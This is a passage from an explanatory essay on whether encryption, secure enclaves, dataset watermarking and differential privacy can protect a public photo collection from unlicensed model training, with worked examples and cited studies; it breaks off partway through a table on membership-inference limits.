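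Encrypted inference, in which a server runs an already trained network on encrypted images, is more advanced than encrypted training. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) ran ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on encrypted CIFAR-10 images. In batches of 512, it took 8.86 seconds per image and 99 gigabytes of memory on a server with 32 processor cores. At that speed, one pass over the 50,000 training images would take about five days, without computing any gradients. Njungle and colleagues say training lags behind because the server must also compute gradients and weight updates on ciphertexts, repeat the process many times, and store a very large encrypted dataset. An encrypted copy of Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network takes up 52 megabytes, while its weights would fit in about 26 kilobytes unencrypted.

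### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and the administrator never have. Programs inside the enclave work on readable data, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains, so a network can train with ordinary arithmetic. The protection depends on the hardware working as its maker intended.

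Remote attestation lets someone remotely check what software an enclave is running. Suppose the company rents a machine with an enclave, and the group has approved a particular training program. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The group checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and sends the decryption key for its photographs only if both checks pass. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same sequence for protecting a model's weights, which the enclave decrypts only inside its own memory. If the approved program outputs only trained weights, the company gets the classifier without getting the photographs.

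Attestation shows the group which program has its photographs and what kind of hardware is running it. The strength of this evidence depends on the enclave's design and on trust in the manufacturer's attestation system, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. Attestation doesn't show whether the program does only what the company says it does. A company could write one that trains a classifier and also hides photographs in the last few digits of the weights, so somebody on the group's side has to read the code.

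*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that issues signed records of training runs. The prototype avoids a similar problem by letting users choose inputs and settings but not run their own code, which rules out much of what machine learning researchers do. Each record contains hashes of the dataset and the finished model, so it would link the company's classifier to the bird collection more directly than any test of the classifier's answers. But the prototype doesn't use enclaves yet, and a company training without permission would be unlikely to request a record.

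Enclave protection adds very little overhead compared with homomorphic encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same training jobs with and without it on eight B200 GPUs. For a network with 41 billion weights, about six million times as many as Mihara's, each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. The slowdown was 11% for a network of a different design and reached 24% with a faster 8-bit number format. All of the added time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the enclaves were secure.

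Results from training in enclaves depend on recent hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that most widely available enclaves are in ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. NVIDIA's H100, an older GPU, supports enclaves but leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unprotected. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the next generation protects both.

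Physical access is a harder weakness to fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards enclaves with very low overhead, even if they are less resistant to physical attack. If the company keeps the machine in its own building, it can take as long as it likes to attach probes to the circuit board. The group would be safer if a cloud provider hosted the machine, but it would then have to trust the provider's staff. The group could also avoid enclaves by running approved programs on its own computers, if it can afford them and the company doesn't mind exposing its model to the group.

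Once the company has readable weights, neither an enclave nor homomorphic encryption limits how it uses them. An owner who wants continuing control would have to keep the model inside the enclave too and let the company send it queries.

Enclaves are already in commercial use, but mainly to protect things other than licensed training data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product that hides customers' data from the AI company Cohere while a model processes it. The published work on licensed training data consists of designs. NVIDIA has outlined a marketplace in which enclaves download datasets, fine-tune a model on them and trigger payments. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (2026) proposes that people pool their data and sell the right to run programs on the pool without handing over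 copies. *Aegon* (2026) proposes a system for licensing publishers' content to AI platforms and states that no earlier work applied hardware attestation to such licensing. There seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a developer training on licensed data in an enclave, although a private contract could easily have gone unreported.

### Research that requires looking at the data

Researchers do more with a dataset than train on it. If a classifier keeps confusing two species of warbler, an ornithologist will want to look at the photographs it got wrong, because the labels may be at fault. Other researchers outline each bird by hand to create a new training task, or look for photographs that appear in both the training and test sets. Someone may notice that every picture of one species shows the same garden feeder, which means the classifier could be recognising the feeder instead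 of the bird. A program running in an enclave can find exact duplicates, but most of this work requires a person to see the pictures.

Encryption also makes outside scrutiny harder. Researchers could count the non-commercial licences in MegaFace only because they could examine the collection. A photographer who suspects that the bird group used her pictures without permission could search the group's dataset if it were public, but not if it were encrypted. A system that protects the group's rights in its collection could therefore also hide the group's infringement of other people's rights.

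Homomorphic training also hides its progress from whoever runs it. In Mihara's design, the server follows a schedule fixed in advance, and only the key holder can check the network's accuracy. In unencrypted trials on a breast cancer dataset, Mihara found that one way of scaling the inputs made training diverge in all ten runs. A researcher working on ciphertexts would have learned this only after asking the key holder to decrypt the results. An approved program in an enclave can report its accuracy during training, though every extra output might leak photographs. Asad and Grunseid note that protected GPUs disable the usual tools for finding slow code because those tools could expose the contents of memory.

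Researchers could still run studies that need only a final score, such as a comparison of ten training algorithms on the same photographs. The group could support more kinds of research by publishing a sample, perhaps ten photographs of each species, and keeping the other 98,000 available only through the service. Researchers could then write and debug their programs on the sample before submitting them for a full run.

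## Does a digital watermark in the data show up in the model?

Encryption and enclaves limit who can read a dataset, whereas a digital watermark leaves it open to everyone and lets its owner recognise a copy. The bird group could hide a watermark in every photograph and publish the collection as before. The changes are too small to see, so researchers could still look at the photographs and train models on them.

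One classic method, spread-spectrum watermarking, starts with a secret key. A random number generator uses the key to produce a pattern with one entry per pixel, either +1 or −1. The owner multiplies the pattern by a small strength and adds it to the image. In the notation of *Improved Content Based Image Watermarking*, with *I* for the image, *W* for the pattern and *k* for the strength, the marked image is

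*WI* = *I* + *kW*.

Suppose four pixels have brightness values of 120, 135, 90 and 110, and their pattern entries are +1, −1, −1 and +1. With a strength of 2, the brightness values become 122, 133, 88 and 112.

To check a suspect file, the owner recreates the pattern from the key, multiplies each pixel by its pattern entry and adds up the products. The four original pixels give 120 − 135 − 90 + 110 = 5, and the marked ones give 122 − 133 − 88 + 112 = 13. Marking raises the sum by 2 per pixel. The picture itself adds a random amount, here 5, because the pattern is unrelated to the bird.

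Over a whole photograph, the mark easily outweighs that random amount. Take an image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all, whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50. The detector first subtracts the average brightness. For an unmarked image, the sum then averages zero over all possible keys, with a standard deviation of 50 × √65,536 = 12,800. The mark adds 2 × 65,536 = 131,072, so the expected score is

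131,072 / 12,800 = 10.24 standard deviations.

The owner declares a match when the score passes a threshold. *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (2007) derives the threshold from the highest false positive probability the owner will accept. With a threshold of 6, the bird group would wrongly match about one unmarked photograph in a billion and miss about one marked photograph in 90,000.

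The score equals *k*√*N*/σ, where *N* is the number of pixels and σ is their standard deviation, so small images are harder to identify. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture would score only 1.28, but if 100 such pictures carry the same pattern, the owner can combine them for a score of 12.8. An owner who has the original can also subtract it from the suspect file, which removes the picture's random contribution to the score. *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) calls this private detection.

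Hong, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Feasibility of Training Neural Networks with Visibly Watermarked Dataset* that cropping, rotating or resizing an image can easily destroy a hidden watermark. Training software often makes these changes automatically to give a network more varied examples.

### What a marked copy proves

A score of 10 leaves little doubt that a file came from the group's release. This is useful if somebody sells the photographs as their own or reposts them in breach of the licence. Hong and colleagues consider a similar dispute, in which Alice shares a collection with Bob so that he can train networks on it, and Bob resells it or claims to have made it.

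The origin of a copy matters less in a dispute about training. Suppose an investigator finds the bird photographs on the company's disks, and the detector confirms where they came from. The company can answer that anyone may download the collection and that an employee was only evaluating it. The licence restricts what people do with the files, and the mark contains no information about that. Training logs would be much better evidence. (A mark becomes more useful once a court has made a company disclose its training files, particularly if the company has renamed them or mixed them with others.)

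Watermarks are more useful for restricted datasets, because the owner can give every recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose the group approves 500 users and marks each user's copy with a different pattern. If a copy leaks, the group tests it against all 500 patterns. With a threshold of 6, the chance that any of the 499 wrong patterns matches a given photograph is about one in two million.

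The owner can also hide a message, such as a user number. *Performance Evaluation of Spread Spectrum Watermarking using Error Control Coding* (2012) uses a separate pattern for each bit. Seventeen bits are enough to number 131,072 users. In *SERUM*, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) assign each user of an image generator a different combination of patterns from a shared set. Twenty patterns taken three at a time would distinguish 1,140 users.

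A per-recipient mark identifies whose copy leaked, but that person may not have leaked it, since a thief may have taken it from their laptop. The owner also has to know who received which copy. Everyone who downloads a public dataset gets the same files with the same mark, so the mark can't identify any one of them.

The bird group's website could generate a new version for each download, but the group would then have to verify each visitor's identity, which would make the public dataset restricted. If one user put a copy on a mirror, everyone who downloaded it there would have files that point to that user. Researchers would also be comparing their algorithms on slightly different photographs, though at a strength of 2 this would hardly matter.

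### Why a classifier seldom reveals a watermark

The detector needs 65,536 brightness values to correlate with the pattern, but the company's classifier returns only species names and perhaps probabilities. The objection that infringers don't disclose their training data therefore makes sense for classifiers, the only models that Li and colleagues considered in their 2022 paper on black-box verification.

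The watermark could still matter if it changed the classifier's answers, but training rewards a network for using whatever helps it predict the label. A pattern that appears in all 100,000 photographs provides no information about the species, so responding to it doesn't improve the network's predictions. An owner could tie a watermark to particular labels, as some unlearnable noise is, but that would be a dataset watermark, which is designed to be learned.

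Hong and colleagues tested how well networks learn from images with a visible watermark. ResNet50 reached 95.4% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When the images carried a fixed watermark, it reached 94.9% or 94.7%, depending on how strongly the watermark was blended in. AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, fell from 82.7% to 78.5% or 73.5%. Evidently, the better network could learn well despite a visible watermark. The study measured only accuracy and did not test whether the watermark had left a trace in the networks.

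Classifiers sometimes learn watermarks by accident. Many ImageNet photographs contain visible Chinese text added by earlier owners or distributors, and researchers had already noticed that networks associated this text with the class "carton". To examine how far the problem extends, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, stamped a random string of seven characters on each of 998 ImageNet images, making separate versions with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with digits. They then ran all the images through 20 widely used networks trained on ImageNet.

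For each of a network's 1,000 classes, the researchers measured how well the class score separated stamped images from unstamped ones. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stamped image scores higher than a randomly chosen unstamped one. An AUC of 0.5 means the stamp makes no difference to the ranking, values near 1 mean it raises the score, and values near 0 mean it lowers the score.

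Nearly all the networks had classes that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters, and GoogLeNet had 285 of them. These classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with Chinese writing, but the classes most sensitive to Latin characters, Hindi characters or digits were things that normally have text on them, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images reduced performance by 10.6% on average.

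Watermarks can therefore affect classifiers, but this kind of sensitivity would be poor evidence for a dataset owner. The stamps were large and visible, with a font size of 30 on images 224 pixels wide. They were also random strings, so the networks were responding to Chinese text in general, not to one owner's mark. Any other training set with similar text in similar places might have the same effect. Bykov and colleagues also compared the scores for every class, whereas the company's interface might return only the top class's name. The sensitivity is also easy to reduce. When they adapted one network to a new dataset, they suppressed most of it with no significant loss of accuracy.

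Neither paper tests a faint hidden pattern, so the claim that ordinary hidden marks don't show up in classifiers depends mainly on the argument about what training rewards. That argument is good, but it applies only to marks unrelated to the labels.

### Image and video generators

Neither obstacle applies to an image generator. Its output is a picture, so the detector has pixels to examine. The generator also learns to produce images like those in its training set, so it should learn a pattern that all of those images share. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, trains on pictures with added noise and learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

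Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, tested whether a diffusion model would learn a hidden mark from its training images. They trained one network to create 128 faint patterns and another, the decoder, to recognise them. They blended one pattern into every aeroplane image in CIFAR-10, 10% of the dataset, and trained a diffusion model on the whole dataset. At their preferred strength, the pattern changed a pixel by at most about six brightness levels out of 255.

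They then generated 12,800 images, sorted them by subject with an ordinary classifier, and used the decoder to guess which of the 128 patterns each one contained. If the generator had not learned the watermark, the decoder should have found the chosen pattern among the aeroplanes about as often as any of the 127 unused patterns. It found the chosen pattern far more often, with a p-value well below one in a million.

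The signal was weaker when Ditria and Drummond marked fewer images or used a fainter pattern.

| Marked images | Share of dataset | Pattern strength (λ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CIFAR-10 aeroplanes | 10% | 0.025 | Far below 0.000001 |
| A fifth of CIFAR-10 aeroplanes | 2% | 0.025 | 0.00005 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 0.025 | Far below 0.000001 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 0.010 | 0.194 |

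The marked class in CIFAR-100 gave a clearer signal than the marked fifth of the aeroplanes, although it was a smaller share of its dataset. Ditria and Drummond explain that a mark is less effective when many unmarked images show similar things. This would matter to the bird group if the company mixed the group's goldfinch images with a million others.

They also watermarked every portrait of a person wearing glasses in a collection of celebrity portraits, 4.8% of the total, and generated 1,024 faces with a model trained on the collection. The decoder found the watermark in all but one of the generated faces that a classifier identified as wearing glasses.

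This was an early result from small models. The CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and the portraits 128. Ditria and Drummond also used learned patterns instead of random +1s and −1s, and trained the decoder to cope with common changes such as cropping and rotation. That training raised the decoder's accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 49% to 85%.

In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on watermarked CIFAR-10 images. They detected the watermark in 82.5% of the model's outputs, using a test that flags 1% of unmarked images. They then trained a second model on the first model's outputs and detected the watermark in 82.2% of the second model's outputs.

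Both of those models worked directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion and many other high-resolution generators are latent diffusion models, which compress each image into a compact code and learn from the codes. When Meintz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, detection fell to chance for all four kinds of mark they tried, even when they trained the model on a single marked image 800 times.

They found that the signal disappears at two points. Compression removes fine detail, which made one kind of mark undetectable. The other three kinds remained detectable after compression but were lost while the model learned to remove noise from the compressed codes. Ditria and Drummond's pattern might do better because it is blurred and so has less fine detail to lose, but they did not test it on a latent model.

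A compression step that keeps images recognisable must preserve most of what people can see, so visible watermarks are likely to survive it. Stable Diffusion has produced pictures with recognisable versions of the Getty Images watermark, and these pictures became part of a lawsuit. *VMDT* (2025), a study of video generators, found the letters "sh" from the "shutterstock" watermark in a few clips by a model called VideoCrafter2. Every video in that model's training set carried the watermark. Other developers reduced the problem by using unmarked videos in the later stages of training.

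Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* cites tests by The Washington Post in which OpenAI's video generator Sora produced clips with the logos or watermarks of TikTok, Twitch and the National Basketball Association. Such a logo suggests that similar clips were in the training data, but it doesn't show where the developer got them, because a TikTok video may have been reposted many times with its watermark intact.

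Hidden marks can also survive latent diffusion if they affect more of the picture. Kociszewski and colleagues mix one fixed noise pattern into the random noise from which a generator starts each image. They report that the mark remains detectable in the outputs of other models trained on those images. *BitMark* (2025) reports a similar result for a different type of generator, and attributes it to small changes in everything from the image's fine detail to its overall structure. Both methods mark images as a generator creates them, so they could protect a dataset of synthetic bird images but not one of photographs.

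### Music and instrument generators

Some of the best evidence that old-fashioned watermarks can survive training comes from sound. Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, used a technique from 1996 that hides a very short echo in a recording. If *x*[*n*] is the sound at sample *n*, the marked sound is

*x*[*n*] + 0.4*x*[*n* − δ],

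where δ is the delay. With δ = 75, the echo arrives 1.7 milliseconds after the original, too soon for listeners to hear it as separate. A standard mathematical transform turns the echo into a spike at position 75, which a detector can measure.

Tralie and colleagues put the same echo in every clip of a training set and trained three generators of very different designs, with about 5 million, 32 million and 222 million parameters. The generators turn a sound, such as singing, into the sound of the instrument they trained on. The training sets contained about eight hours of drums, six of singing and three of guitar. All three designs reproduced the echo, although the largest sometimes confused echo delays of 75 and 76. The echo was weaker in the larger models.

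They also tried a pattern of 1,024 random +1s and −1s, spread out as a series of very faint echoes. This is close to the classical method for images. They trained only the two smaller designs on recordings marked this way, partly because the largest had given poorer results. For both designs, the detector could distinguish a model trained on marked recordings from one trained on clean ones.

These conditions were favourable because every clip carried the mark and each model learned a single kind of sound. Tralie and colleagues also took a version of the largest model trained on clean recordings and trained it further on marked ones, and it picked up the echo less strongly. A company adding the owner's recordings to an existing product would be closer to this case.

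Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, tested a more realistic generator, MusicGen, which composes music from a written description. They further trained one copy of it on ten-second clips, half of them watermarked, and a second copy on the same clips without watermarks. They then gave both copies the openings of 200 other clips and compared the continuations. The AUC in the table below is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a continuation from the copy trained on watermarked clips than to one from the other copy.

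| Mark | Same in every clip? | Sound quality (1 to 5) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 Hz tone | Yes | 2.1 | 0.78 |
| 10 Hz tone, too low to hear | Yes | 4.6 | 0.71 |
| AudioSeal, applied once | No | 4.4 | 0.49 |
| AudioSeal, applied 25 times | No | 2.6 | 0.60 |
| AudioSeal, applied 50 times | No | 1.9 | 0.71 |

The audible tone had a measurable effect (AUC 0.68) even when only 10% of the clips contained it. The effect was also specific to that tone, since the model trained on 440 Hz was no better than the clean copy at continuing an 880 Hz tone.

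But the test conditions favored the owner. The openings also contained the mark, and even the clean copy sometimes continued the tone, so the result depends on comparing the two copies. An owner investigating a commercial product has no clean copy to compare it with. Epple and colleagues also acknowledge that the inaudible tone is easy to remove.

### Repeated marks and one-off marks

AudioSeal, a modern watermark that adapts to each recording, did no better than chance when applied once. Generators may learn marks that repeat and miss marks that vary. Averaging gives a good reason to expect this. If all 100,000 bird photographs contain the same pattern at a strength of 2, so does their average. If each photograph has its own random pattern, the patterns nearly cancel, leaving an average of about 2/√100,000 = 0.006 per pixel. A generator could then reproduce a pattern only by memorising the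 photograph that contains it. Similarly, Ditria and Drummond chose a fixed pattern because they expected a model to have trouble learning marks that change from image to image, especially from a small set of marked images.

The AudioSeal results only partly fit this explanation. MusicGen converts sound into a compressed code before learning from it, and this conversion removed most of the mark. The detector's accuracy on converted clips was 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Applying AudioSeal 50 times to each clip raised the accuracy to 89%, and the generator then began to reproduce the mark, although the mark still differed from clip to clip. The marks must have something in common, since one detector recognises them all, and the generator may have learned it. Surviving the model's compression therefore seems to matter at least as much as being identical in every clip. In related work on tabular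 data, *RaMark* (2026) found that existing watermarks for generated tables disappear when somebody trains a new generator on those tables, because the marks are not part of the statistical relationships that the new generator learns.

Li and colleagues' objection to watermarking is therefore reasonable for the classifiers they were studying, provided the mark has no connection with the labels. It also holds for generators if each file's mark is unrelated to the others, or if the generator's compression removes the marks. But it is too strong as a general claim about trained models, because several generators have reproduced marks that their training files shared. The objection depends on infringers never releasing anything that resembles their training samples, and generators are built to produce such material.

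The group could also detect a mark that is too faint to find in any single generated picture. Suppose the company trains a generator on the bird photographs and its pictures contain the group's pattern in the right place, but at a strength of 0.1 instead of 2. One picture would have an expected score of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. For 400 pictures, the combined score would be 20 times as high, or about 10. However, an accidental match between the pattern and a typical goldfinch could also produce a high combined score, because generated goldfinches resemble one another and the match would add up across pictures. The group could check for this by testing the same 400 pictures against a thousand random patterns that it had never used.

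## Whom does differential privacy protect?

An owner who hides a mark in a dataset hopes that a trained model will reveal something about the data it learned from. Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model can reveal. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes DP as a data holder's promise to a data subject that taking part in a study will not affect them. It gives the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would rise whether or not he had taken part, so by this standard the study has not compromised his privacy.

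In the bird example, the person who benefits might be a photographer whose garden appears in one of the pictures. The company would have to make the promise, because it trains the classifier. The group's only role would be to examine the classifier for traces of particular photographs, which DP researchers call an attack.

### The guarantee for a single record

The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a network. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

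Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped, so neither adding nor removing the record can make any result much more likely. Epsilon sets the limit through the factor e^ε, which is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. Delta is a small allowance for failure, and *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) explains why it must be tiny compared with one divided by the number of records. A program that publishes one of the group's 100,000 photographs at random would satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1/100,000, even though it always exposes somebody's picture.

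Counting is the simplest case. Suppose the group wants to publish how many of its photographs show a goldfinch, and the true number is 530. Adding or removing one photograph changes the count by at most 1. The group hides a change of that size by adding noise *z* from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). At ε = 1, the noise exceeds 5 in either direction only 0.7% of the time.

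If the published figure is 531.3, the added noise is 1.3 for a true count of 530 and 2.3 for a true count of 529. The densities of these noise values are proportional to e^(−1.3) and e^(−2.3), so they differ by a factor of e, the most the definition allows at ε = 1. A reader learns that there are about 530 goldfinches but can't tell whether a particular goldfinch is among them.

No later computation on the published figure can weaken the guarantee, a property known as post-processing. But publishing more figures does weaken it, because their ε values add up. If the group released the same count 100 times with fresh noise, the total ε would be 100, and a reader could average the noise away.

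### Training with clipped gradients and noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which modifies a few steps of ordinary training and is the standard way to train a network with DP.

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
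3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by replacing *g* with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*). If *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to the total for every weight, and divide by the batch size.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.
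6. Update a running total of the ε spent so far, and stop when it reaches the chosen limit.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the network, just as the goldfinch count could change by at most 1. With that limit, the trainer knows how much noise will hide the change.

Abadi and colleagues work through an example that suits the bird collection. Each batch contains 1% of the records, here 1,000 photographs, and training runs for 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accounting method puts ε at about 1.26, while the best earlier method would have given 9.34 for the same run. The noise and the finished network are the same either way, and only the proof has improved. Epsilon is therefore an upper limit on what a model leaks, and sometimes a very loose one. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) trained a model for which a simple analysis gave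 an ε of 8,421 and a refined one gave 10.

With *C* = 1 in this setting, a single photograph can shift the batch total by at most 1, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 4. Because there is noise in every direction, its total length in a network with 25 million weights is about 4 × √25,000,000 = 20,000, whereas 1,000 clipped gradients can add up to 1,000 at most. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step and largely cancels out, while the photographs' gradients keep pointing in similar directions. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, consider this imbalance inevitable in large models. They show that it makes the usual rules for choosing a large network's learning rate from experiments on a small one fail, and propose new rules.

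### Why an unauthorised trainer can ignore it

All six steps take place in the trainer's software. The group can't attach clipping and noise to the photographs it publishes, and a company that ignores the licence has no duty to add either. Li and colleagues objected in 2022 that DP requires changes to the training process. They were therefore right, at least if they meant DP-SGD.

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) wrote that analysts who want the benefits of differential privacy must accept that "raw data can never be accessed directly". A hospital can meet this condition by training a classifier on its own records and releasing only the classifier. The owner of a public dataset can no longer do so, having already published the files.

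Even a company that uses DP for other reasons might not apply it to the bird photographs. Developers often train a network on public data without any protection, then use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private records. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) defines public data as data free of privacy constraints. Its benchmarks use ImageNet and LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images, as public data. ImageNet qualifies despite its research-only terms because they are not a privacy constraint. The bird photographs would probably also be treated as public and left unprotected.

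The group could make DP-SGD a condition of its licence but would struggle to check whether a company had complied. Querying a model can show only that it leaks at least a certain amount. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a model with a proven limit of ε = 10 and established only that the true value was at least 0.04. Inspecting the company's method might not show compliance either. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in DP proofs are notoriously easy to make, and their public leaderboard lists every result as unverified until somebody confirms it. An attested enclave could show which training program ran, if the company agreed to use one.

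### The cost in accuracy

DP-SGD usually makes a model less accurate, so the company has a reason to avoid it, and a licence requiring DP would burden permitted researchers too.

Differential privacy greatly reduces the accuracy of image classifiers trained from scratch. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, compares the best ImageNet accuracy without DP, about 90%, with 39.2% at ε = 8. The best unprotected classifiers also tend to be larger and to use extra data, so DP doesn't account for the whole difference. The drop is much smaller when training starts from a network already trained on public images. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports a drop of less than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 for such a network.

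CIFAR-10 is an easy case because its photographs resemble those in ImageNet. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports larger performance losses on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, which don't resemble ImageNet photographs. Without DP, the classifier scored 81.8 on a scale where guessing gives about 50. With DP, it scored 67.2 at ε = 1, and relaxing ε to 9 raised the score only to 69.3. When training with DP started from random weights, the classifier did barely better than guessing.

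The main reference point for language models is Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters and was the largest open model trained entirely with DP when it came out in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without DP. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

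| Test | ε | Score with DP | Score without DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | 8 | 39.2 | About 90 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 8 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| CheXpert, pretrained on ImageNet | 1 | 67.2 | 81.8 |
| HellaSwag, VaultGemma and Gemma 3 | 2 | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA, VaultGemma and Gemma 3 | 2 | 11.2 | 39.8 |

Google's researchers judge VaultGemma comparable to unprotected models from about five years earlier. It also took an unusual amount of computation for its size. Private training needs very large batches to keep the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients, and VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, equal to about four passes through a collection of 13 trillion.

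In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that VaultGemma's answers were less factually accurate than those of Gemma models trained without DP. They also found that DP training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes false statements more likely.

### From one photograph to the whole collection

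Suppose the company uses DP-SGD anyway, with ε = 1. The guarantee covers one photograph, but the group cares about all 100,000. What it implies for several photographs follows from removing them one at a time. Let *D*₀ be the full dataset, *D*₁ the dataset with one photograph missing, and so on down to *D*ₖ, which lacks *k* of them. Each neighbouring pair differs by one record, so with δ = 0 the definition applies *k* times in a row:

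Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] ≤ … ≤ e^(*k*ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*].

Under a property called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes *k*ε for *k* records. Together, the records can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(*k*ε), so the protection weakens quickly as *k* grows. For ten photographs at ε = 1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. If a result had a 1% probability without those photographs, the bound would allow any probability up to 100% with them. Only results rarer than one in 22,000 are still subject to a limit. For 50,000 photographs, the factor has 21,715 digits, so the bound gives no useful protection.

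A positive δ makes the guarantee meaningless after even fewer photographs. Each step adds a δ, which every later step multiplies by e^ε, for a total of δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)) after *k* steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this sum alone exceeds 1 from the thirteenth photograph onwards. As a rule of thumb, Vadhan puts the limit at ln(1/δ)/ε records, which is 11.5 here.

A useful classifier has to depend on the collection it was trained on, although the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that it reveals anything about that collection. A network trained on 100,000 labelled bird photographs can name birds, which it couldn't do if it had been trained on 100,000 pictures of static. To hide which of the two sets it had used, the company would need an ε of about 1/100,000 per photograph. At that setting, the noise added to the goldfinch count would typically be around 100,000, while the true count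 is 530. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful when ε is less than one divided by the number of records.

DP therefore limits only what the network can learn from individual photographs. The company can still learn what the photographs have in common, such as the yellow wing bar of a goldfinch, and these shared features make the collection commercially valuable.

The company could choose a larger unit of protection. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) suggest protecting all of a user's data together when the data clearly map to users. If the company trained on material from 10,000 sources and treated each source as one record, the guarantee would cover the group's entire collection. But it would also hide the company's use of the collection from the group.

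### How the guarantee can hide unauthorised training

Membership inference is exactly what DP limits. Let *S* be the set of all classifiers for which the group's test answers "yes, this photograph was in the training data". The probability of landing in *S* when the photograph was used is the test's true-positive rate. When it wasn't used, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting both into the definition gives

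true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

This limit applies to any test, even if the group has the network's weights. Erlingsson and colleagues take it from a 2013 paper by Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman. The table leaves out δ, which is negligible here.

| ε | Most members a test can catch at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
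| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit from this formula | No limit from this formula |

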